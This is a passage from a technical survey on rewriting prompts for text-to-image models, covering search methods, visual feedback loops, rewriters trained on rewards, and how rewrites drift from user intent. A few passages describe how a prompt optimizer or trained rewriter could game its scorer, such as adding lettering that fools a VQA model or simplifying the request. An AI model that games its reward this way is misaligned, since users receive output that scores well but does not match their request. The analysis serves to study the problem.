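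Most individual rewrites did not improve the score. On MSCOCO with LDM-2.1, the average rewrite scored below the user prompt until round 23 with Llama 2 and round 8 with GPT-3.5. This is partly because some captions already had perfect scores, which rewriting could not raise. Without those captions, the average rose above the starting score at round 6 with Llama 2 and round 2 with GPT-3.5. The early gains therefore depend on choosing the best rewrite, and a system that picked one at random would often have lowered the score.

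### Guessing what the scorer rewards

OPT2I's instructions depend on the scorer. The DSG version explains that the results are answers to yes/no questions, and the decomposed CLIPScore version explains that they measure the presence of visual elements. A developer who changes the scorer has to write new instructions, and may not know what the new scorer rewards. When Kim and colleagues removed the description of the scorer from an OPRO-style optimizer, it needed about twice the prompt budget to reach the same score. The earlier prompts and their scores contained clues to what the scorer rewarded, but the rewriter used them poorly.

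Their method, RATTPO (Reward-Adaptive Test-Time Prompt Optimization), adds a step that turns those clues into explicit guesses. Kim and colleagues first posted it in 2025, and this description follows their revised 2026 version. The first round produces eight plain paraphrases. In each later round, a language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring prompts from the history, up to 16 of each, and writes four hints, each a different hypothesis about what would raise the score. For each hint, a separate call to the language model produces two new rewrites, with the eight best prompts so far as examples. After 20 rounds, the system has tried 160 rewrites and returns the one with the highest score.

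One example is a prompt for a Van Gogh-style painting of a raccoon in formal clothes, with a cane and a garbage bag. With DSG as the scorer, one hint was to make the cane and the bag "unmistakably visible as separate objects". The rewrite puts a narrow cane in one paw and describes a large black bag separately. With ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences, the prompt "A car drives on a road" led to hints about scenery and lighting. The rewrite puts the car on a sunlit Mediterranean road among olive trees and lavender fields.

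The main DSG test used the 64 of the same 185 PartiPrompts that had the lowest starting scores. Kim and colleagues re-ran OPT2I with its original instructions but a current language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also rewrote prompts for the other methods. They scored each prompt on ten images during the search, then computed final scores on images from ten new seeds.

| Method | Help for the rewriter beyond earlier prompts and scores | After 80 rewrites | After 160 rewrites |
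|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | – | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| OPRO | none | 0.615 | 0.619 |
| OPT2I | answers to each question | 0.627 | 0.643 |
| OPRO with description | a written account of how DSG works | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| RATTPO | four hypotheses per round | 0.639 | 0.650 |

The difference between OPT2I and RATTPO is too small to mean much. Over 64 prompts, a gap of 0.007 is equivalent to changing one prompt's score by less than half a point, and Kim and colleagues describe the two as matching. The more useful result is that RATTPO scored about as well without the answers to the questions or a description of DSG. It also scored higher with 80 rewrites than plain OPRO did with 160.

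OPT2I, which uses question-level feedback, beat plain OPRO by 0.024, but OPRO with a good description of the scorer did just as well as OPT2I, so either kind of information may be enough. The table can't isolate the effect of question-level feedback, because the methods also differ in the wording of their instructions and in how many earlier prompts the rewriter sees.

RATTPO needs several hypotheses per round to benefit from them, because a single one is often wrong and commits the whole round to one direction. The DSG score was 0.622 with one or two hypotheses, almost the same as with none, but 0.650 with four and 0.645 with eight. The low-scoring prompts also helped. When the language model saw only the best prompts while forming its hypotheses, the score fell to 0.639. Showing the rewriter the mixture of good and bad prompts, with no hypotheses, gave 0.632.

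The extra step makes each round slower, but on an A100 GPU RATTPO took less time than plain OPRO to reach OPRO's final score. The gains were similar with other language models, at 0.179 with Llama 4 Maverick and 0.163 with Mistral Small 4, compared with 0.174 with GPT-5.6 Luna. With FLUX.1-schnell as the image model, the gain was smaller, at 0.131.

#### A preference that belongs to the scorer

Every scored search learns, to some extent, what its scorer rewards, and RATTPO does so explicitly. The clearest evidence comes from ViPer, a scorer that predicts which images one individual will like. Kim and colleagues optimized prompts for one person's ViPer score, then checked the resulting images with the scores of nine other people. RATTPO gained 0.197 for the target person and 0.021 for the others, while plain OPRO gained 0.124 and 0.023. RATTPO's entire advantage over plain OPRO was therefore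 specific to the target person.

This is the desired result for a personalized scorer, but for a consistency score it is welcome only where the scorer and the user agree. Making the cane and the bag easy to tell apart probably helps both a VQA model and a human viewer. But suppose a VQA model answers yes to any question about written text whenever the image contains lettering, as PaLI almost always did. A hint to add more lettering would then raise the score whether or not the words were right. The search uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a better image from one that exploits a weakness in the scorer. However, RATTPO's guesses are in plain language, so a developer could read them and discard the suspicious ones.

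Kim and colleagues also evaluated OPT2I's prompts on scorers it hadn't optimized. After optimization for DSG, ImageReward rose only from 0.813 to 0.827 and LLMGrader from 86.0 to 86.6, while ViPer fell from 0.497 to 0.478. The small rises in ImageReward and LLMGrader may not mean that the gains don't transfer, because the prompts for those two scorers were very simple, such as "A bird sits on a branch". Many probably had a perfect DSG score from the start, in which case the search would have stopped before changing them.

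RATTPO raises the score largely by deciding things that the user left open. Each hint has to name an aspect of the image that the user prompt leaves unspecified or that the rewriter could refine, and the rewriter then chooses concrete details for it. In the example of the car on a road, the rewriter added lavender, which the user had not mentioned.

### Loops that describe the error

In OPT2I and RATTPO, the rewriter never sees an image. A multimodal model can look at the image and explain what went wrong, which gives the rewriter more information than a failed question does. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) lists GenPilot and ImAgent among the systems that rewrite prompts after such visual checks. VisualPrompter and Google's Maestro have the most detailed published tests of this approach.

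#### Maestro

*MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) begins with an ordinary rewrite that follows Google's published advice on writing image prompts. A language model also turns the user prompt into yes/no questions, much as DSG does. After each image, a multimodal model answers the questions, and for every "no" it explains why the image failed and suggests a fix. The rewriter then edits the best prompt so far.

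One user prompt asked for an antique book with "knowledge is power" on the cover in thick, brushed gold calligraphy. The image had the right words but failed the question about thick brushstrokes. According to the explanation, the lettering looked thin and smooth, more like penmanship, and the suggested fix was to add texture and uneven edges. The next prompt included "thick, impasto gold calligraphy, with visible brushstrokes". In parallel, a second editing step uses the whole image without the questions, so it can catch problems they don't cover. A further check compares each new prompt with the user's requirements before it goes to the image model.

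Maestro chooses between images by comparing them directly instead of adding the answers up into a score to maximize. Wan and colleagues argue that an average hides too much of the information in the separate answers and often agrees poorly with human judgment. A multimodal judge compares each new image with the best one so far, and the winner becomes the starting point for the next round. Such judges can favor whichever image comes first, so the system runs each comparison six times, three in each order.

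The tests used Imagen 3 and allowed only eight images per user prompt. Wan and colleagues kept only prompts whose original wording had failed to produce a perfect image in eight attempts, which removed those that were easily solved by trying different random seeds. The table shows average DSG scores on the remaining prompts from hard PartiPrompts and DSG-1k, a collection of 1,060 prompts from ten sources.

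| Method | Hard PartiPrompts | DSG-1k |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Plain rewrite | 0.855 | 0.815 |
| LM-BBO | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| OPT2I | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Maestro | 0.921 | 0.882 |

Wan and colleagues emphasize that Maestro beat OPT2I on the score that OPT2I was optimizing. But eight images is a small fraction of the 600 that OPT2I could use in 2024, and OPT2I needs time to build up the history it learns from. The result shows that written criticism makes better use of a few images, but not which method would do better with hundreds. Maestro also uses DSG-style questions to decide what to edit, which makes its good DSG score less surprising.

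LM-BBO is an earlier loop in which a multimodal model revises the latest prompt based on the latest image, even if an earlier attempt was better. It did about as well as a plain rewrite with no feedback. Maestro makes the same kind of revision but starts from the best image so far. In Wan and colleagues' tests of Maestro's separate parts, keeping track of the best image improved results on both the DSG score and the judge's preferences.

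Maestro also has a different goal from OPT2I. It makes one image per prompt and returns the best one, so a prompt can win because of a lucky seed. This hardly matters to someone who wants a single picture, but an average score over several seeds is a better way to choose a prompt for reuse.

#### VisualPrompter

*VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects the prompt only once. A language model breaks the user's prompt into separate facts with the DSG method, and a vision-language model checks which of them are missing from the first image. The language model then writes a new one-sentence prompt that adds details about the missing facts and leaves the others unchanged. For "An old man riding a unicycle", the new prompt has the man balancing on a unicycle "with a single upright wheel". A final step adds a few style words such as "4k" and "elegant", whether or not the user asked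 for a style.

On DSG-1k, this raised the share of questions that images passed from 72.1% to 77.0% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 79.1% to 84.3% with FLUX.1-dev. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 gained only 2.0 points, and its scores on descriptions of human poses fell from 65.9% to 61.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to that model's difficulty with poses and long text.

They also tested the parts separately on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gives the most direct evidence on whether feedback from the image helps. In the second row of the table, the system changes something only if the first image fails a question. When the prompt is unchanged, the system just makes another image.

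| | Same prompt | Direct rewrite by a language model | Rewrite built from separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checking the image | 72.1% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| After checking the image | 73.8% | 73.0% | 77.0% |

Without feedback, neither kind of rewriting improved on the user prompt. With feedback, a direct rewrite still did slightly worse than generating a second image from the unchanged prompt. Only targeted additions with feedback clearly raised the score, by 4.9 points, and 1.7 of those points could have come from the second attempt alone. These tests used Qwen2 as the language model. In a separate test, direct rewriting by the newer Qwen3-32B lowered the score from 67.4% to 60.9% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and barely changed it with FLUX.1-dev, from 79.2% to 79.7%.

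VisualPrompter is also far quicker than a long search, though slower than NeuroPrompts, a trained rewriter that needs only one image. Wu and colleagues measured the time from prompt to finished image with FLUX.1-dev on an A100 as 34.3 seconds for VisualPrompter and 20.3 seconds for NeuroPrompts.

#### When to stop rewriting

Newer systems treat rewriting as one option among several. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a shift from prompt rewriting and repeated editing toward loops that check each result and then call a generation or editing tool. *EPIC*, for example, checks every image against a fixed list of requirements. If the failure is confined to one part of the picture, it can edit that part directly. This avoids a common problem with rewriting, where a new prompt can fix one object but spoil another that was already right. If the layout is wrong or an error persists, *EPIC*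 makes a new image from a rewrite prepared in advance.

Long searches may also be unnecessary with current models. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) tests a loop in which a Gemini model either accepts an image from Qwen-Image or criticizes its structure, its match to the request and its appearance. The corrections helped, but the gains leveled off quickly once the main errors were gone. A specially trained rewriter started with a better prompt and needed fewer corrections.

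## Training a rewriter on the score

A search like OPT2I starts from scratch with every request. The alternative is to run the loop on thousands of training prompts and use the scores to train the rewriter, so that it writes a high-scoring prompt on the first attempt. The image model stays fixed and only turns each rewrite into a picture for the scorer.

In the notation of the OPT2I objective, training looks for the rewriter weights *θ* with the highest expected score:

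*θ̂* = argmax over *θ* of E[*S*(*p*₀, *I*)], where the rewriter with weights *θ* turns *p*₀ into *p*, and *I* is an image made from *p*

A search maximizes the same score over the wording of one prompt. Training a rewriter instead maximizes the average score over rewrites, seeds and all the training prompts. The score is the *reward*, so training raises the probability of rewrites whose images scored well and lowers it for those whose images scored badly.

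Training a rewriter moves computation from each request to the training run. Kim and colleagues put the training time for Promptist, an early rewriter, at 80 days on one V100 GPU. An OPT2I search took 10 to 28 minutes on the same type of GPU. If each search used a single GPU, the training took as much GPU time as about 4,100 to 11,500 searches, a number of requests that a busy service would soon exceed.

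In exchange, the developer gives up checking each result. OPT2I keeps the user's prompt among its candidates, so it can return that prompt if no rewrite scores higher. A trained rewriter normally changes every prompt, including those that already worked, and no scorer checks the image afterwards. Habits it learned from the training prompts therefore affect every user.

### Promptist, trained mainly for aesthetics

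Hao and colleagues introduced Promptist in 2022. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on pairs of plain and polished prompts, and then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. They mainly aimed for more attractive images, but the reward also depended on how well the images matched the prompt.

The rewritten prompts look like those experienced users wrote at the time. In an example from Kim and colleagues, Promptist turned "A car drives on a road" into a prompt with the names of two artists, "4k", "Highly detailed" and two mentions of "Trending on artstation". In another, the user asked for a raccoon with a top hat, a cane and a garbage bag. Promptist kept the hat and the cane and added the same style words, but left out the bag.

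In 2024, Mañas and colleagues tested Promptist on MSCOCO captions. Promptist lowered the DSG score by 3.56 points with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image model it was designed for, and by 3.29 points with LDM-2.1. OPT2I raised the score by 14.16 and 11.21 points on the same two models.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in 2026, when Promptist raised the average DSG score from 0.475 to 0.552. Their test differed from the earlier one in several ways, at least two of which favored Promptist.

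First, many of the MSCOCO captions already had a perfect score, which a rewrite could only match or lower. Kim and colleagues used the 64 PartiPrompts with the lowest starting scores, so a rewrite had much more room to raise the score and less room to lower it.

They also had Promptist write 16 versions of each prompt and kept the one with the highest DSG score, whereas Mañas and colleagues report no such selection. The best of 16 rewrites can beat the user prompt even when the average one is worse, as happened in the early rounds of OPT2I. The final scores came from new seeds, so the gain wasn't just due to lucky images. But the gain doesn't show that a single Promptist rewrite, which is what a user would normally get, helps on hard prompts.

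Plain paraphrasing with a current language model reached 0.617 in the same test, with 160 attempts instead of 16. PAG, a later rewriter also trained mainly for aesthetics, reached only 0.508. Promptist did much better on ImageReward, the human-preference scorer, raising the score from 0.813 to 1.092. Plain OPRO reached 1.144, but with ten times as many rewrites.

### RePrompt and rewards within a group

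Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RePrompt*, aimed directly at getting the content right. Their rewriter is Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that first writes out its reasoning about the scene and then the new prompt. The image model during training was FLUX.1-dev. The reward has four terms:

| Term | What it rewards | Text it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | An image that people would probably prefer | Not specified |
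| Vision-language judge (GPT-4V) | Visual quality and agreement with the request | User prompt |
| Format | +1 for reasoning and prompt in the required layout, otherwise −1 | The rewriter's whole output |
| Length | +1 for 15 to 77 tokens (word pieces), otherwise −1 | Rewritten prompt |

It makes sense to measure length on the rewritten prompt, because the image model has to process that text. Agreement has to be scored against the user prompt, so that the rewriter can't gain by simplifying the request. ImageReward, one of the two equally weighted image terms, takes a text as well as an image, but Wu and colleagues don't specify which prompt it receives. If it receives the rewritten one, the rewriter could still raise half of the image reward by simplifying the request.

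#### A small example

The training method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each user prompt, the rewriter produces a group of four candidates, and the image model makes an image from each. The method then converts each total reward *r* into an *advantage*:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the user prompt is "a photo of a couch below a vase", and the four rewrites get these invented rewards:

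| Rewrite | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A vase on a high shelf, with a couch directly beneath it | 3 | +1.41 |
| A vase on a windowsill, with a couch under the window | 2 | 0 |
| A couch in a living room, with a vase on the wall above | 2 | 0 |
| A couch with a vase standing beside it | 1 | −1.41 |

The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4), or about 0.71. Training makes the first rewrite more probable and the last one less probable. The same weights produce all the rewrites, so this also changes how other prompts are rewritten. The rewriter may learn to mention a shelf whenever one object should be above another.

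Two restraints keep the changes to the rewriter small. The first limits how much any one rewrite can contribute. Once the top rewrite is 1.2 times as probable as before, its contribution stops growing at 1.2 × 1.41, or 1.70. The second penalizes the rewriter for moving too far from a reference version, usually the rewriter as it was before this stage.

The method compares rewrites only with each other. If the user's original prompt would have earned a reward of 4, the first rewrite would still get an advantage of +1.41. The model therefore learns which rewrite is best, but not when to leave a prompt unchanged.

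#### What training added

On GenEval, RePrompt raised the overall score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.76. The table leaves out single objects, which were almost always right.

| Prompt from | Two objects | Counting | Colors | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
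| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| RePrompt | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Here "untrained" means that the language model had no special training for rewriting. Untrained GPT-4 achieved three quarters of RePrompt's gain in the position score, but it lowered the counting score from 0.75 with the user prompts to 0.68. The other two untrained models lowered the counting score even more. RePrompt scored 0.77 on counting, barely above the user prompts. Much of the benefit of training was therefore that rewriting no longer made the image model worse at counting.

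Wu and colleagues emphasize a 77.1% improvement in position, which compares RePrompt (0.62) with the untrained Qwen model (0.35), not with the user prompts.

The training prompts probably helped too. Wu and colleagues adapted GenEval's six templates, filled them with 288 everyday objects and removed any overlap with the test. The rewriter was therefore trained on thousands of prompts with the same form as the test prompts. Gains on T2I-CompBench, which has different prompts, were smaller in most categories.

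The training had two stages: supervised training on 8,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on another 1,000. Supervised training alone raised the overall score only from 0.68 to 0.69. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 0.72, and both stages together raised it to 0.76. Combining them helped most with position, where each stage alone reached a little over 0.40 and both together reached 0.62.

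Written reasoning also helped. Without it, reinforcement learning left the score at 0.68 instead of raising it to 0.72. Wu and colleagues add a mathematical argument that reasoning makes the rewards less variable, and so easier to learn from. They split the variance of the reward into two parts:

total variance = average variance within one line of reasoning + variance between lines of reasoning

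Because the first part can't exceed the total, they conclude that reasoning reduces the variance. But in training, each of the four candidates comes with its own reasoning, so the second part is still there, which makes the experiment better evidence than the proof.

Training RePrompt took about six hours on eight A100 GPUs, far less than Promptist required. Generating an image with RePrompt took 30 seconds, compared with 20 for FLUX alone and 140 for Idea2Img, which revises the prompt over several rounds.

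### Learning from a winner and a loser

GRPO needs a reliable score for every image. Chen and colleagues considered such scores too noisy, so they compared pairs of images instead. They used *iterative direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

For each user prompt, the rewriter produces five candidates, and the image model makes one image from each. The judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares every pair of images in both orders, separately for three criteria:

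- *Quality* covers malformed hands, impossible shadows, illogical scenes and similar defects.
- *General alignment* uses a list of questions that the judge first draws from the user prompt.
- *Physical alignment* concentrates on counts, positions and whether each attribute belongs to the right object.

The better image gets +1, the other gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. Each candidate takes part in eight comparisons per criterion, so its total can range from −24 to +24. The candidate with the highest total is the winner, the one with the lowest is the loser, and the other three are left out of training.

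The rewriter then learns from this pair by minimizing

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*w*/*w*ᵣ) − log(*l*/*l*ᵣ)])

Here *w* and *l* are the probabilities that the rewriter assigns to the winner and the loser, and *w*ᵣ and *l*ᵣ are their values at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner becomes twice as probable and the loser half as probable, the loss falls to 0.63.

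Each candidate gets only one image, so a lucky seed can decide which candidate in a pair wins. This luck should partly average out over the 10,000 prompts in each round. After each round, the improved rewriter produces the candidates for the next one. Six rounds used each of the roughly 60,000 training prompts about once. Many of these were real user prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of prompts and image preferences, and the rest came from the training portion of T2I-CompBench++.

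The rewrites grew longer with almost every round. For "an anime girl in a kimono", the first rewrite mentioned intricate patterns on the kimono. By the fourth round the rewrite placed the girl in a garden among cherry blossoms, and by the fifth it put a waterfall behind her. Chen and colleagues found that longer prompts tended to have higher win rates, and their reward had no term to limit length. RePrompt's limit of 77 tokens would have prevented much of this growth.

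The two groups disagree about supervised training. Chen and colleagues left it out because, in early experiments, it made the rewriter explore less and fit the training prompts too closely. RePrompt gained 0.04 from it. The tests may explain the difference, since supervised training on GenEval-like prompts is more likely to help on GenEval than on the varied requests of real users.

Chen and colleagues report a GenEval score of 0.79, against 0.76 for RePrompt with the same image model. However, their score for the user prompts was also higher, at 0.70 against 0.66, so rewriting raised their score by 0.09 and RePrompt's by 0.10. Their rewriter had 70 billion parameters, while RePrompt's had 3 billion. Size had only a modest effect in their own tests with FLUX.1-schnell, where rewriters with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75.

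Like GRPO, this method never compares a rewrite with the user's prompt during training. This can matter when the image model already does well. JanusPro's GenEval score fell from 0.79 with the user prompts to 0.68 with the rewritten ones, although Chen and colleagues suspect that JanusPro was overfitted to that benchmark.

### Aesthetics against alignment

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of their rewriter. The *general rewriter* used the three criteria above. The *aesthetics rewriter* added a fourth, in which the judge chose the more beautiful image. They tested both on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, compared each image with one from DALL-E 3. The table shows the win rates with FLUX.1-dev.

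| Prompt from | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.513 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.408 |
| Untrained rewriter with examples | 0.531 | 0.363 | 0.457 | 0.450 |
| General rewriter | 0.536 | 0.491 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| Aesthetics rewriter | 0.576 | 0.800 | 0.391 | 0.589 |

The general rewriter raised alignment from 0.360 to 0.575. The aesthetics rewriter reached 0.800 on aesthetics but only 0.391 on alignment, below the untrained rewriter's score. It still has the best average, so a developer who compared only averages would choose it even though it follows the request less closely than the general rewriter.

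With this image model, the aesthetics rewriter still scored slightly higher on alignment than the user prompts, but it missed most of the improvement that training could have brought. With JanusPro, it scored lower than the user prompts, at 0.317 against 0.392.

Ties may explain why adding one criterion did so much damage even though two of the four criteria still concerned alignment. If all five candidates show the requested objects, most alignment comparisons end in ties and add nothing to the totals, while one image in a pair is nearly always prettier. The aesthetics criterion would then decide many of the pairs.

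The judge's instructions also allowed unrequested content without penalty under both alignment criteria, unless it overwhelmed the main subject. An extra fountain, for example, could therefore raise an image's beauty score, usually without lowering its alignment scores.

The rewrites fit this explanation. One user asked for a realistic picture of a fat man in a suit watching iguanas in a petting zoo. The aesthetics rewriter put him in a golden chair among fountains, statues and waterfalls, and omitted that he was fat. The general rewriter kept his build and his suit, but added iguanas climbing on his arms and had him feed them leaves. For "a low light photo of a city at night", the aesthetics rewriter's prompt included a "kaleidoscope of twinkling lights", and the picture came out too bright.

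As expected, the rewriter improved at what the judge measured, and other properties often got worse. In tests with FLUX.1-schnell, the general rewriter had win rates of 0.494 for quality and 0.561 for alignment. Removing the quality criterion lowered the quality rate to 0.364. Removing general alignment lowered the alignment rate to 0.521, and removing physical alignment lowered it to 0.504.

A milder form of the trade-off appeared even without the aesthetics criterion. When Chen and colleagues continued the general training past six rounds, alignment kept improving while quality and aesthetics declined. They suggest that a larger set of prompts would help, because the later rounds reused old ones.

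### A rewriter that judges its own images

The judge in these systems is a separate model that doesn't change during training. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one model, VILA-v1.5-8b, as both the rewriter and the judge. It can read images as well as text. They hoped it would become a better judge as it became a better rewriter.

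Yang and colleagues first trained the model on about 104,000 prompt pairs and 52,000 example judgments. A larger model, VILA-40B, wrote the judgments. Where human ratings of the images existed, the researchers kept only the judgments that agreed with those ratings.

After that, the model supplied its own rewards in a cycle:

1. It writes eight versions of a user prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes an image from each.
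2. It scores each image for aesthetics, likely human preference and relevance to the user prompt. It does this three times and averages the results.
3. The prompts with the highest and lowest totals form a winner and a loser for DPO. If the totals are equal, the system discards the pair.
4. The model also grades its own written judgments, and the best and worst of these form further pairs that train it as a judge.

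Two rounds of this, with 10,000 and then 20,000 prompts, gave the following results on test prompts from the BeautifulPrompt collection:

| Stage | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 5.50 | 0.27 |
| After supervised training | 5.95 | 0.25 |
| After round 1 | 6.31 | 0.24 |
| After round 2 | 6.59 | 0.24 |

The images became more attractive, but they matched the user prompts less closely, as measured by CLIP. Most of that decline came from the supervised stage, before self-rewarding began. The relevance score seems to have prevented a larger decline, since removing it caused the CLIP score to fall to 0.22 in a test by Yang and colleagues. Some of the decline may only reflect a change of style, because CLIP scores are sensitive to style.

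Elaborate prompts written by hand show a similar trade-off. On another collection, DiffusionDB, experienced users' prompts had a higher aesthetic score than simplified versions of the same prompts (5.87 versus 5.47) but a lower CLIP score (0.26 versus 0.28). Promptist also had a CLIP score of 0.26, with an aesthetic score of 6.26. The trade-off therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and the rewriters may have learned it from the human prompts they imitated.

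Training with the model's own changing rewards produced a higher aesthetic score (6.59) than training with a fixed judge (6.26). It is less clear that self-rewarding made the model a better judge. On pairs of images that people had compared, its agreement with them rose from 48.0% to 66.1% after supervised training and to 66.4% after the first round of self-rewarding, so nearly all of the improvement came from the supervised examples.

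Twenty volunteers preferred the final images to those from the user prompts in about 61% of comparisons, and to those from the supervised version in about 55%. But they were asked which image they found more appealing, so their answers don't establish whether the images followed the request.

If the judge and the rewriter share the same weights, both may misread a prompt in the same way, and the judge may then reward the rewriter's mistake when it scores the image. A separate judge can also be wrong, but it is less likely to be wrong about the same prompts.

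### A judge built for the task

*PromptEnhancer* (2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, takes the opposite approach and trains a special judge, AlignEvaluator. It covers 24 points, in six groups, on which image models often fail, including counts, materials, hand movements, written text and the positions of objects. Some address weaknesses of older scorers. One is negation, as in a bowl of beef noodles with no scallions. Another is working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The large ball broke the table because it was made of metal."

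Twenty of the points concern only the match between image and text. The other four, all about actions, also require sound anatomy and structure, so a six-fingered hand holding chopsticks should lose points. Training uses one overall score per image, so the reward doesn't identify which point failed.

As with RePrompt, the rewriter writes out its reasoning before the prompt, and training has a supervised stage followed by GRPO. The supervised stage is much larger. The Hunyuan team started from 3.26 million images and had a captioning model write short descriptions to stand in for user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into detailed prompts, and automatic checks removed rewrites that changed the meaning or lost information. Human annotators then looked at the resulting images and chose the best rewrite for each prompt, which left 485,119 examples. GRPO used about 50,000 other simulated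 prompts, made from different images.

Annotators were asked to choose the rewrite that best matched the user's intent and gave the best picture. But the prompts were machine-written descriptions of existing images, with no user behind them, so the annotators had to guess what a person who typed those words would have wanted.

The judge was also trained on images paired with long rewritten prompts, but during GRPO it compares each image with the short user prompt. Using the short prompt keeps the reward tied to the user's request, but the judge may be less accurate on short prompts because they mention few of the details it was trained to check.

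The Hunyuan team reports that its rewriter clearly improves alignment when used with its own image model, HunyuanImage 2.1. In *GenOlympiad*, however, the 32-billion-parameter version barely changed GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. A rewriter trained with one image model may do little to improve a much stronger model's results.

The supplement to the CVPR 2026 version of *PromptEnhancer* includes the rules that Gemini followed when it wrote the training examples. Gemini had to keep the subject, its color, size and position, and any text meant to appear in the picture. If the user named no style, it had to assume a photograph unless the content suggested something else, although another rule was not to assume that the sentence described a photo. The supervised stage teaches the rewriter to imitate these choices, so someone who types "a lake shaped like a guitar" without naming a style will probably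 get a photograph.

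## What the user's intent is and what counts as drift

Whether a rewrite has drifted depends on what the user wanted, which the prompt only partly specifies. For example, a user who types "a lake shaped like a guitar" and gets a photograph may be pleased or may have pictured a cartoon, since the prompt fits both.

### What a prompt states and what it leaves out

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example "a monkey cutting a cake". The prompt *states* a monkey, a cake and an action, and *implies* a knife or some other tool. What a prompt implies can also depend on where the user lives. If the prompt describes a man counting money in a car, the banknotes and the position of the steering wheel differ between countries. Even the stated part can be unclear. "A painting of a horse" could mean a picture in a painted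 style or a picture of a framed painting.

Users can also have details *in mind* that the prompt neither states nor implies. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, imagine a request for a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more than the food. They express this as a weighted share of everything the user wants:

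utility = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the importance of detail *i*, from 0 to 1, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the final prompt includes that detail and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the user wants a family at breakfast (weight 1), an oak table (0.8) and pancakes (0.2), but types only the first. A rewriter that adds pancakes and a glass table scores (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. One that adds an oak table and cereal scores (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If the image were for a pancake recipe, the weights of the table and the pancakes would swap, and so would the two scores, although the user might type the same words.

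This formula treats intent as a list of details, so it can't represent a user's wish to leave something open. One participant interviewed for *Promptify* (2023), for example, generated many versions of a vague idea for a game character, then refined the prompt using the versions they liked. A detailed rewrite of the first prompt would have settled the character's details too early.

People also differ in what they want left open. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota et al., 2026) showed users images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books" and asked what should vary. One user wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. The prompt looks the same whether a user wants a detail to vary or doesn't care about it.

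### Four kinds of drift

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that, other things being equal, a good image should fit all the scenes that the text fits, and only those. The same idea works for rewritten prompts. Let *W*(*p*) be the set of scenes that fit a prompt *p*. If *p* changes only the wording of the user's original prompt *p*₀, then *W*(*p*) = *W*(*p*₀). Contradiction, omission and addition each change the set. Narrowing shows up in the images, which cover less of *W*(*p*₀) than the user wanted.

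| Kind of drift | What happens | Example for "four brown monkeys" |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No scene fits both prompts | "Three brown monkeys" |
| Omission | The rewrite allows scenes that the user ruled out | "Some brown monkeys" |
| Addition | The rewrite rules out scenes that the user wanted to allow | "Four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset" |
| Narrowing | The images are more alike than the user wanted | Four images, all of the same species in the same pose |

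The example of an addition comes from *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. The paper is about training the image model, but prompt rewriters share the problem it describes. An image showed three monkeys instead of four, and a vision-language model had to revise the prompt. The prompt already said "four", so a useful revision had to contain something new. The model's revision gave the right count but also added a mossy log and golden sunset light.

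New words are not always drift, however. When OPT2I rewrote "a horse riding an astronaut", it added that the horse's legs were around the astronaut's body. Riding already implies this, so the addition rules out very little that the user would have accepted. The mossy log isn't implied by its original prompt. It counts as drift if the user had another setting in mind or wanted to see several, but not if the user was happy to let the system choose. A reader can usually spot contradictions and omissions by comparing the two prompts, but additions are harder to judge without asking the user.

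#### Less variety

A single picture of a monkey has to show a particular species, but several pictures can leave the species open by showing different ones. Narrowing is therefore a property of the whole set of images a user receives.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, measured how prompt length affects this variety. They generated images from six seeds using prompts of 250 to 450 words, either whole or cut to the first three sentences or the first one. Their measure, the Vendi Score, is roughly the number of distinct images in a set, so six near-copies score close to 1. Longer prompts gave less variety with every image model they tested.

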